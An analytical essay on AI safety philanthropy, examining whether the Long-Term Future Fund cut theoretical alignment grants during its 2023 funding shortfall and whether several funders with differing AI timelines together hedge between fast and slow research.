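A grantmaker who is enthusiastic about an unpopular theory can fund work on it only while there is money to spend. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money and had to reject or delay projects it would have funded a year earlier. Its choices that year are a rough test of whether funders cut speculative work first when money is scarce.

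### How the money ran out

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed the Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022. Donations to the Long-Term Future Fund were soon low. Linchuan Zhang (posting as Linch, 2023) attributed much of this to the collapse, which left other organisations with budget gaps. He also blamed a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency.

Meanwhile, more people were applying. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants up to that spring (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), records 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new one.

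By July 2023 the fund's reserves were just under $1 million, about a month's spending. It evened out its spending over months but not over years, partly because donors had complained about money sitting idle. Someone planning five years of theoretical work therefore depended on whatever donors had given that season.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the fund's largest backer and had provided 40% of its money in 2022 (Bergal and her co-authors say about 45%). It then replaced its fixed grants with an offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. The fund wanted more independence from Open Philanthropy, and the match also addressed *fungibility*, the tendency of one funder to give less when another gives more. An extra dollar from a small donor might previously have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, but now it led Open Philanthropy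 to give two dollars more. The match also made a fall in donations more damaging, since every $100,000 that other donors failed to give would cost the fund $300,000.

The appeal that Zhang and Caleb Parikh published in late August set out the sum for the next six months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0M |
| Share of running costs | $0.2M |
| **Wanted** | **$6.2M** |
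| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7M |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4M |
| **Expected** | **$2.1M** |
| **Short** | **$4.1M** |

Donors could close the gap by giving another $2 million. Open Philanthropy would add $2.1 million to match the first $1.05 million, which would use up its matching funds, so the remaining $0.95 million would be unmatched.

While it waited, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar. By 13 September it had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, enough for about $550,000 of grants a month, a little over half the target. In November, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) still described good applications that the fund had turned down for lack of money. Donors eventually used up the whole match. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports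 that the bar peaked in about September 2023 and then fell back to roughly its level of early 2023.

### What fell below the line

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, illustrates what grants the fund would have made with different budgets. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each band of the list, and Zhang altered and blended them. The resulting 20 grants are fictional but meant to be representative.

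Only one of the 20 grants is clearly for conceptual research, and four are clearly for empirical research. The other 15 are for policy, biosecurity, training and so on, or don't specify what kind of alignment research they would support. The table shows the first band in which each of the five appears.

| Six-month budget | Conceptual | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | | New ways that highly capable narrow models can fail ($55,000) |
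| $1M | | A new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5M | | Safety evaluations of machine-learning systems ($75,000) |
| $7.5M | A move into agent foundations ($85,000) | Human evaluations of language models ($11,000) |
| $10M | | |

In August the bar was somewhere between the $1 million and $5 million bands, so the agent foundations project was well below it. This is only weak evidence that the fund ranked theory lower, because the applicant was a computer scientist whom the fund had already paid to learn machine-learning safety, "without substantial results". That record might have put an empirical proposal below the bar too. Also, two of the five projects are in the $7.5 million band, so the theory project would have had a 40% chance of landing there if the order had been random.

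Managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and an application's average score had to reach a set bar for it to be funded. The bar was 2.0 before FTX collapsed in November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. The $7.5 million band in the example corresponds to a bar of 2.0, so the fund would probably have paid for the agent foundations project before the collapse but not afterwards, even in the months before the shortage was at its worst.

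In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Four are empirical, including a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour in language models and a three-year doctorate on predicting what AI systems will do. None is conceptual, although some probably would be if theoretical proposals clustered near the funding threshold.

The two sets of examples contain one conceptual project and eight empirical ones, almost the same proportion as the fund's real grants from May 2023 to April 2024. So theory doesn't seem to be overrepresented at the margin, though nine partly invented examples aren't enough to be sure.

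Zhang describes a typical borderline applicant as a final-year student or recent graduate of a leading university who shows some signs of ability but whose proposal doesn't much impress the fund managers. Such an applicant would usually have been just above the funding bar before November 2022 and slightly below it afterwards. Grants to these applicants are speculative whatever their subject, because they are mainly bets on the applicant's potential.

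### Why a higher bar could hurt divisive projects

Suppose three managers score a theory proposal and one of them gives it the maximum of 5. The other two then have to give it at least the following score on average:

| Funding bar | Average needed from the other two |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2.9 | 1.85 |

Before FTX collapsed, the fund could approve a project if one manager believed in it and two others were nearly indifferent. By August 2023, the other two had to rate it almost as high as the old funding bar. This would matter less when one manager was very excited, since the fund tended to lean towards those grants, and sometimes only one person scored an application. But a shortage of money could make the fund need broader agreement, even if no manager thought less of theory than before.

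### Grants before and after

The Long-Term Future Fund's real grants are better evidence than its fictional ones. The next table uses the award dates in the fund's April 2023 report and in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*. The sorting and totals rely on short descriptions of each grant, so another reader's shares could differ by a point or two.

| Award date | All listed grants | Conceptual grants | Conceptual share of money |
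|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2022 | 164 ($6.82M) | 7 ($0.39M) | 5.7% |
| November 2022–March 2023 | 81 ($2.65M) | 8 ($0.18M) | 6.8% |
| June–September 2023 | 41 ($1.19M) | 1 ($0.02M) | 1.6% |
| October 2023–April 2024 | 74 ($3.22M) | 5 ($0.28M) | 8.9% |

The table leaves out April and May 2023, when the fund was still spending about $1 million a month. Theory research was well funded in those months because of the grants to Vanessa Kosoy and Samuel Brown.

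The higher funding bar after FTX collapsed did not visibly harm theoretical research. In the following five months, the fund made more grants for conceptual work than in the previous ten months, although the grants were smaller. It paid for work on agent foundations, the theory of optimisation and whether an AI would let people correct it.

Over four months in the summer of 2023, the fund made only one conceptual grant, $19,248 for Viktor Rehnberg to study the risks of *learned optimisation*, in which a trained system develops a search for goals of its own. It also made at least 17 empirical grants, worth about $660,000. Funding for conceptual work seems to have almost stopped, while empirical work continued on a reduced budget.

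But bad luck could explain much of this. In the other three periods, about 6% of the grants were conceptual. At that rate, 41 grants would include two or three conceptual ones on average, with about a one in four chance of one or none.

The recovery to 8.9% depended heavily on a $200,000 grant to John Wentworth, without which the share would be 2.8%. The first two theory grants after the summer, to Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, were retroactive and so hardly speculative.

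The apparent four-month gap between Wentworth's two grants began just as the funding bar peaked. The shortfall may have made him wait, or he may not have needed the money sooner.

The fund mostly saved money by supporting fewer people. It accepted 37% of applications in the period up to April 2023 and 19% in the next eleven months, while the average grant hardly changed, from about $37,000 to $38,000. Oliver Habryka had wondered whether the fund should instead pay everyone less and accept losing some talented people. Lower pay would have made it easier to cope with shocks, and it might have been better for slow research, since a theorist can sometimes live on 80% of a stipend.

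### Other explanations

By the summer of 2023, demand for grants had risen while money was short. SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, had grown quickly, and many of its participants wanted money to continue their projects. Habryka thought their applications were unusually good and urgent. The Long-Term Future Fund had contributed to this surge by giving the programme $316,000 in 2022.

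At least 16 of the fund's grants from May 2023 to April 2024 mention the programme, and 14 of those were for experiments or interpretability. A theorist could have lost out to one of these applicants without anyone deciding to cut theory. But the programme also trained theorists, including Rehnberg and Matt MacDermott, whom the fund had paid in March 2023 to continue his research on agent foundations.

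The fund was also recruiting managers, two of whom, Lauro Langosco and Lawrence Chan, were to focus on technical alignment. Langosco had worked on demonstrations of alignment failures, and Chan was developing safety standards for AI companies, so both might have leaned towards empirical work. But Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, had done alignment research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Habryka, who had backed Kosoy and Alexander Turner, was still there. In a question session that September, Zhang said managers sometimes disagreed about whether a research project could save the world or was useless. The fund hasn't published individual scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the new managers rated theory lower.

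There is little sign that the fund as a whole had turned against theory. The only research field for which it announced a stricter standard was mechanistic interpretability, which is empirical. Any loss of faith in theory over the summer would also have been brief, because the managers gave Wentworth $200,000 the following January.

The timing of applications may matter as much as these other factors. Kosoy had just received two years of funding and Brown one year, so neither had reason to apply that summer. In a field this small, a funder can seem to have lost interest when two or three people don't need a grant.

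### Applicants on hold

Some applicants didn't know that their grants were on hold. In the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one reader described an applicant who hadn't heard about the hold and suspected it explained the silence. Another commenter had applied at the end of April and sent two emails over four months without a reply. The fund apologised and said it had written to explain. Neither commenter said what the project was about, and no theorist seems to have published an account of losing funding in the shortfall.

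A hold can hurt someone living on short stipends as much as a rejection, because a rejected applicant at least knows to look elsewhere. The shortfall also slowed other decisions. Managers spent time trying to place the held grants with other funders, and one said they deliberated longer over each borderline case because the competing projects were better.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place to send these applicants, but it didn't want to commit to evaluating every application the fund liked but couldn't afford. A fund manager who also worked there estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical AI safety research and only one person working full-time on grants in that area. The manager thought it might support some of the SERI MATS participants, which would have helped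 experimentalists more than theorists.

One reader asked the fund to publish the applications it couldn't afford, with their scores, so that other donors could pay for them directly. Parikh offered a fictional example of what he could share, but the reader wanted real projects. A public list would have exposed applicants who hadn't agreed to it. But it might have especially helped theorists, because donors who can't judge a proof could at least have seen that a manager at the fund rated it highly.

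Habryka's Lightspeed Grants gave agent foundations more than twice what the Long-Term Future Fund gave to all conceptual research between May 2023 and April 2024. Total funding for theory may therefore have risen while one of its regular funders almost stopped paying for it. But Lightspeed ran only once, so it couldn't fund the renewals its grantees would need a year or two later.

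## Whether many funders together hedge against uncertain timelines

In 2023, Lightspeed Grants was paying theorists at about the time the Long-Term Future Fund almost stopped doing so. Nobody seems to have planned this, but one might hope for more of it in a field with many funders. If some donors expect powerful AI in two years and others in twenty, their grants together could prepare the field for both, even though no single donor's grants would.

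A group of funders hedges against uncertain timelines if its combined spending would produce useful results whether powerful AI comes early or late. Having many funders doesn't guarantee this. They have to disagree about timing, or at least spend as if they did. Their money has to be independent, so that one market crash or one adviser's change of mind can't remove it all. Research suited to early arrival and research suited to late arrival each need enough money to produce something. And funders mustn't offset each other's spending, as when a large donor notices a small one paying for theory and cuts its own theory budget by the same amount.

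### Should an altruist hedge at all?

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible on average should put each dollar where its expected value is highest and accept that it may achieve nothing. A family with all its savings in one company should usually spread them, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling the money would help, but an altruist doesn't have this reason to diversify.

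This seems right for a small donor. Suppose the field spends $9.1 million on fast research and $0.9 million on slow research, the best split in the earlier logarithmic model if slow research has a 10% chance of maturing in time. A donor with $10,000 thinks the chance is 20%. By her estimate, extra money adds value at a rate of $1/9.1$, or about 0.11, per $1 million in fast research and $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22, in slow research. She should give the whole $10,000 to slow research, because her gift is too small to change either rate much.

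As a funder with $8 million puts more money into one kind of research, the returns fall until the other kind becomes a better use of money, so it ends up funding both even if it doesn't care about risk. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky gave rapidly diminishing returns as one reason to put significant resources behind each worldview he found highly plausible, rather than backing only one. By a worldview he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. He was thinking of choices such as helping people today, helping animals or protecting the far future, but the argument also applies to timelines.

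Disagreement between experts is a less straightforward reason to hedge. In this model, a donor who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 15% should spend as if it were 10%, so her uncertainty doesn't justify a bigger budget for slow research. She would have reason to increase that budget if she learned that well-informed people put the chance at 50%, because this gives her grounds to raise her own estimate.

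One funder could do all of this alone by asking around and adjusting its grants, but separate funders help because people are bad at acting on views they don't hold. Someone who believes in theoretical work is probably more likely to spend weekends looking for promising theorists than someone who merely concedes that it has a chance. Researchers also need to be able to speak freely. In the 2023 appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund, Linch Zhang argued that more independent funders would let small projects disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying about their next grant.

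### Two funders with different timelines

Suppose a funder with $8 million thinks slow research has a 10% chance of maturing in time, and a funder with $2 million puts the chance at 50%. The best share for slow research is still $p/(1+p)$ for each of them, or 9.1% for the large funder and 33.3% for the small one. How much slow research the field gets depends on whether each funder takes the other's spending into account.

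If neither does, each uses the formula to divide its own budget. The large funder spends 9.1% of $8 million, or $0.73 million, on slow research, and the small funder spends a third of $2 million, or $0.67 million. The total is $1.39 million, about 14% of their combined budgets.

Now suppose only the large funder adjusts its spending. It cares about the field's total, and it wants 9.1% of the full $10 million, or $0.91 million, to go to slow research. The small funder already pays $0.67 million, so the large one adds $0.24 million. That brings the total back to 9%, the share the large funder would have chosen if it controlled all the money, so the small funder's patience changes only who pays.

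If both funders adjust, the small one moves its entire $2 million to slow research, because it wants $3.33 million to go there and sees far less. That $2 million is more than twice what the large funder wants spent on slow research, so the large funder stops funding any. It would prefer an even lower total but can't take back the small funder's money, so slow research ends up with 20% of the combined funding.

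| Who adjusts to the other | Large funder's slow money | Small funder's slow money | Slow share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0.73M | $0.67M | 14% |
| Only the large funder | $0.24M | $0.67M | 9% |
| Only the small funder | $0.73M | $2.00M | 27% |
| Both | none | $2.00M | 20% |

The same two funders, with the same beliefs, can therefore produce a combined share anywhere from 9% to 27%. It isn't obvious which share is best. If they averaged their estimates, weighting each by its budget, they would get a chance of $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$, and the formula would give a best share of 15%. Funders who ignore each other happen to come close to that share. Giving both estimates equal weight would raise the chance to 30% and the best share to 23%, which is nearer to the result when both adjust.

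The effect also depends on the patient funder's size, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the patient funder has only $0.5 million of the $10 million. Even if it gives everything to slow research, a large funder that adjusts will add only enough to bring the total to $0.91 million, which is again 9%. The patient funder raises the total only once it controls more than 9% of the money. Between 9% and a third, the share of money going to slow research equals the patient funder's share of the money.

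In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed that moving wealth among people who all contribute to a public good can leave the total contribution unchanged, because the contributors adjust how much they give.

A large funder can offset a small one's theory grants only if it has theory grants of its own to cut. If it wasn't already funding agent foundations, every dollar from the small funder adds to the total spent on that work.

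### Do the funders disagree about timing?

The funders' grants differ more than their published timelines do. Neither Tallinn nor Schmidt Sciences gives dates, and the AI Safety Fund's one-year limit could come from short timelines or from a small budget.

The largest theory grant in the field went to a group that considers short timelines possible. In July 2026 a new nonprofit called Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving for rigorous alignment research, much of it theoretical. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that superintelligence might arrive within the next few years. It argues that current AI systems can now make real theoretical progress,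 so a well-funded team could use AI to do quickly what academics would do slowly. Resolution also argues that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", so theory makes automated research easier to steer.

Coefficient's $160 million grant reflects Vladimir Nesov's argument about AI finishing the theory. If the automation works, the grant could pay off in two or three years. If it doesn't, the grant becomes a long-horizon bet, because Coefficient will have funded a large group of mathematicians whose results may take a decade to use. That would suit a world where powerful AI comes late, so a donor could like the grant either for its possible quick payoff or for its value under long timelines.

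So the variety in what funders support seems to come mostly from different research tastes and rules, and only partly from different forecasts. It can still work as a hedge, since a hedge depends on the results the research produces, whatever the reasons for funding it. But it is more fragile, because if Tallinn's Recommenders fund theory because they enjoy it and not because they expect to have time for it, one alarming forecast could persuade all of them to drop it at once.

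### Shared money

Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, so the three are not fully independent sources of money. The overlap is small and limited to near-term research, which has other donors.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy was the Long-Term Future Fund's largest backer and provided 84% of the money for its sister fund for effective altruism projects. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy, though Linch Zhang reported that both were leaving, or had left, their positions partly to separate the organisations. The funds' managers made their own decisions, so an applicant rejected by Open Philanthropy could still apply to either fund, but a bad year at Open Philanthropy would have hurt both funds as well.

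Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two donors with the longest records in the field, have also become more alike in what they fund. Both are contributing to the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz has given $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the largest recipients in Tallinn's 2025 round. Moskovitz may have reached the same conclusion as Tallinn's panel independently, but MIRI now depends on two donors who read many of the same arguments.

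Government money is probably the most independent source of funding for theorists, because it doesn't rise and fall with technology shares. The Alignment Project, run by UK AISI, supports work such as a study by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris of how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control. Few philanthropic AI safety funders would have met these two through their usual networks. But about half of Resolution's founders, including Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, came from the team that ran the project, so the government's and Coefficient's bets on theory now depend partly on the same people's judgement.

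### Shared grantees and advisers

FAR.AI and SecureBio appear in both the AI Safety Fund's second group of grantees and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. So does the University of Toronto, probably for the same laboratory, which brings the overlap to three of that group's eleven grantees. Counting these as separate bets would overstate how widely the money is spread.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of FAR.AI's 2025 commitments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000 is about 3% of the $30 million, so FAR.AI would have lost little of its funding if that money had gone to someone else.

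Sharing a grantee can be useful because it protects the grantee if one funder leaves. FAR.AI would survive the loss of any of its smaller funders, while a theorist with a single funder would lose all their funding. Most of the overlap between funders, and so most of this protection, is in near-term research. None of the nine agent-foundations recipients in Tallinn's 2025 round is on the AI Safety Fund's list, and none clearly appears among Schmidt Sciences' projects.

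The people who advise on theory overlap more. Oliver Habryka has worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightspeed and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), and says he has helped distribute more than $150 million through them. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications in four of Tallinn's rounds, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. He warns new donors against conservative regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". Unconventional evaluators could do the same if every donor interested in theory asks the same few.

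### Waiting for someone else to pay

A project that several funders want can also go unfunded because each waits for another to pay. Suppose two donors would each give $100,000 to a theory project if it were the only donor. Each hopes the other will pay so that it can spend its own money on something else. If each independently holds back 60% of the time, the project gets nothing 36% of the time, although both wanted it funded. The charity evaluator GiveWell described this in 2014 as the giver's dilemma. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls it "funder chicken".

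One commenter on that post recalled reading that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators are less likely to support a project if they expect Coefficient Giving to support it. The commenter thought this a particularly bad outcome. The report is second-hand, and the practice could help or hurt slow research. If evaluators leave benchmarks to Coefficient and spend the savings on theory, slow research gains, much as in the row of the table where only the small funder adjusts. If they assume that Resolution's $160 million already covers theory, mathematicians with no connection to Resolution could miss out on funding.

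Lightcone Commons tries to stop funders from waiting for each other to give. When two funders want to support the same organisation, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). If one wants to give it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

This rule would treat the two invented funders quite well. Think of fast and slow research as two organisations. The large funder wants fast research to reach some total of $a$ million dollars and slow research a tenth of that. The small one wants fast research to reach $b$ million and slow research half of that. They share whatever both want, 80 to 20, and each pays alone for any extra. Both have to use up their budgets exactly, so

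$$(a-b) + 0.8b + 0.8(0.1a) = 8$$

$$0.2b + 0.2(0.1a) + (0.5b - 0.1a) = 2.$$

The solution is $a \approx 8.1$ and $b \approx 3.8$. Slow research gets half of $b$, or $1.9 million, which is 19% of the money. That is almost as much as when both funders adjust. However, the large funder now pays $0.65 million of this amount instead of nothing, and the small funder can afford some fast research too.

The first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money and the ARM Fund. Funders can see one another's applications and most of the evaluations before they commit, and a theorist could reach all of them with one application. But donors who watch the same evaluators debate may come to agree about timelines as well as about who pays. Funders may bring their own evaluators and can't block each other's grants, which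 should help a donor who wants to keep making unusual grants.

### Matching pledges

A matching pledge depends on other donors, so it is a weaker commitment than an ordinary grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these pledges in 2025 and gives a boost to applicants who accept one. According to the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, its software estimates how much more a grant would be worth if the outside money needed to claim it were included, allowing for the chance that the applicant won't raise it all. The software then scales up every Recommender's curve for that applicant accordingly. A $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 can at most double the apparent value of the grant.

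The applicant chooses the matching rate. At a rate of 1, Tallinn gives a dollar for each outside dollar. At 0.25 he gives 25 cents, so the applicant has to raise four times the pledge, but the boost is larger.

The four wider theory groups relied heavily on matching funds in 2025, while the agent-foundations researchers hardly used them. The amounts below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The percentages and the outside money needed are calculated from its matching rates.

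| Recipient | Recommended | Matching pledge | Outside money needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | $994,000 | June 2026 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) | $706,000 | $306,000 | $204,000 | December 2025 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 | $275,000 | September 2026 |
| Topos Institute | $220,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | September 2026 |
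| **Four wider groups** | **$2,216,000** | **$1,526,000 (69%)** | **$1,493,000** | |
| **Nine agent-foundations grants** | **$1,880,000** | **$70,000 (4%)** | **$70,000** | December 2025 |

The $70,000 matching pledge was for Live Theory, and the other eight had none. Perhaps they didn't want one, since a mathematician working alone has no donor list or fundraiser and would have to stop doing mathematics to raise the money.

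If we count only money that didn't depend on anyone else, the order of the two groups reverses. The nine agent-foundations recipients had $1.81 million, and the wider groups had $0.69 million. Principles of Intelligence was sure of only $20,000, from the speculation grant it already had. The boost may also have raised its $1.01 million recommendation, so that figure is a less reliable sign of the panel's enthusiasm than it first appears.

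At least one large match succeeded. MIRI raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and received the full $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). It had raised only about $515,000 by Christmas, and the rest came in the last week of the year, including $582,000 on the final day. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz's $10 million followed. This is encouraging for matching, but it is weak evidence that matching can fund slow research, because MIRI now spends mainly on public warnings about superintelligence.

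Smaller groups found it harder to raise the donations needed to claim their matching funds. AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects for newcomers, was still appealing for donations with up to $50,000 of its $110,000 pledge unclaimed. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had to raise $10,000 before it could claim any of its $26,000 match. The full match would have paid for seven months' work. Principles of Intelligence, the Alignment of Complex Systems group and Timaeus don't seem to have announced whether they met their matching targets.

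Timaeus was in a good position to do so. Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Less than a fifth of the smaller grant would have been enough if the money arrived after the pledge and before the deadline. Under the rules, money from Tallinn or any organisation he funds doesn't count, but a gift from a large foundation does, even if the foundation had promised it before the pledge existed.

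Matching is a doubtful hedge because the second funder pays only if the first does. Tallinn wants to bring in other donors and to defer to them somewhat on how much each group should get. But if his money depends on a Coefficient grant and Coefficient loses patience with theory, the group would lose both sources of funding at once, whereas it would still have an ordinary grant from Tallinn.

### How much money is on the slow side?

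Any estimate of the slow side's size is rough. For 2025, the five funders with figures in the earlier table gave or committed about $485 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds about $19 million from three smaller funders, for a total of roughly $504 million that includes some double counting.

The nine agent-foundations grants are 0.4% of the $504 million. Adding the four wider theory groups raises the share to 0.8%, and adding Coefficient's two grants to Timaeus raises it to 1.5%. Counting private grants and theory inside general university funding would raise it further. Much of the $504 million went to policy and recruitment, so slow research's share of *research* money must also be higher than these figures.

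Resolution alone could transform the share in 2026. The same funders expect to give around $1.77 billion this year.

| What counts as slow research in 2026 | Share of expected giving |
|---|---|
| Only agent foundations, if it gets the same amount as in 2025 | 0.1% |
| Resolution's guaranteed $108 million | 6% |
| Resolution's full $160 million | 9% |

The other $52 million for Resolution depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. If the grant covers three years, only about a third of it counts toward 2026, and the upper estimate of long-horizon research's share falls to 3%. That share is therefore between roughly 0.1% and 10% of the money, depending almost entirely on how a single grant is classified.

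Tallinn's fund had about 7% of the total in 2025 and will have about 2% in 2026. In the two-funder model, a patient donor with less than 9% makes no difference if the large donor adjusts fully. Coefficient doesn't seem to adjust this way. It gave Timaeus far more after Tallinn's fund and others had supported it, which suggests that it treated their grants as a recommendation.

### When one funder leaves

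Three theorists continued their work after an earlier funder withdrew or ran low on money. Vanessa Kosoy had depended on MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. MIRI stopped focusing on technical research in about 2022 (MIRI, 2025), and the fund was shrinking. As her grant ran out in 2025, Tallinn's panel recommended $140,000 for her laboratory. The panel also supported Sam Eisenstat, another researcher with long ties to MIRI, and John Wentworth, whose last known grant from the Long-Term Future Fund covered one year from January 2024.

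These look like rescues, although Kosoy and Wentworth might have found money elsewhere if the panel had turned them down. For a while, the Long-Term Future Fund also provided protection in the other direction. Its January 2024 grant to Wentworth was larger than the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to agent foundations in that year's round.

The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, and its successor prefers new projects. If another of Tallinn's panels loses interest in agent foundations, as the 2024 panel apparently did, no other funder has an established record of replacing the lost funding.

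Orthogonal may be a case in which no other funder stepped in. It was due more money in late 2023 than any other agent-foundations group, but it isn't among the recipients of the 2024 or 2025 rounds. It may have closed for its own reasons, found a private donor or never applied. No one has announced a replacement for the Future of Life Institute's five-year doctoral fellowships, which are on hold. Cases like these are hard to find because theorists who give up and take software jobs rarely announce it, while those who find new funding appear on the next grant list. The known rescues therefore probably make the system look safer than it is.

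Timaeus is the best example of funders working in sequence. Manifund counts $143,000 from its regrantors in August 2023, $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn, and $3.5 million from Coefficient in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution. Manifund calculates that the 2023 donations "returned" 53 times their value if Timaeus is credited with a fifth of Resolution's grant. That share is a guess, and the return consists of other people's donations, so the figure measures how well the early donors predicted what Coefficient would fund. It doesn't show that any AI system is safer. But early money from small funders evidently kept the group going until a large one supported it.

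The merger also made Timaeus's funding less varied. Several funders had helped it get that far, but it is now part of Resolution, whose only funder for now is Coefficient. Resolution has a small regranting budget for outside researchers and hopes to attract other funders once it has results. If Coefficient withdrew before other funders joined, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round would replace about a fifth of Coefficient's grant.
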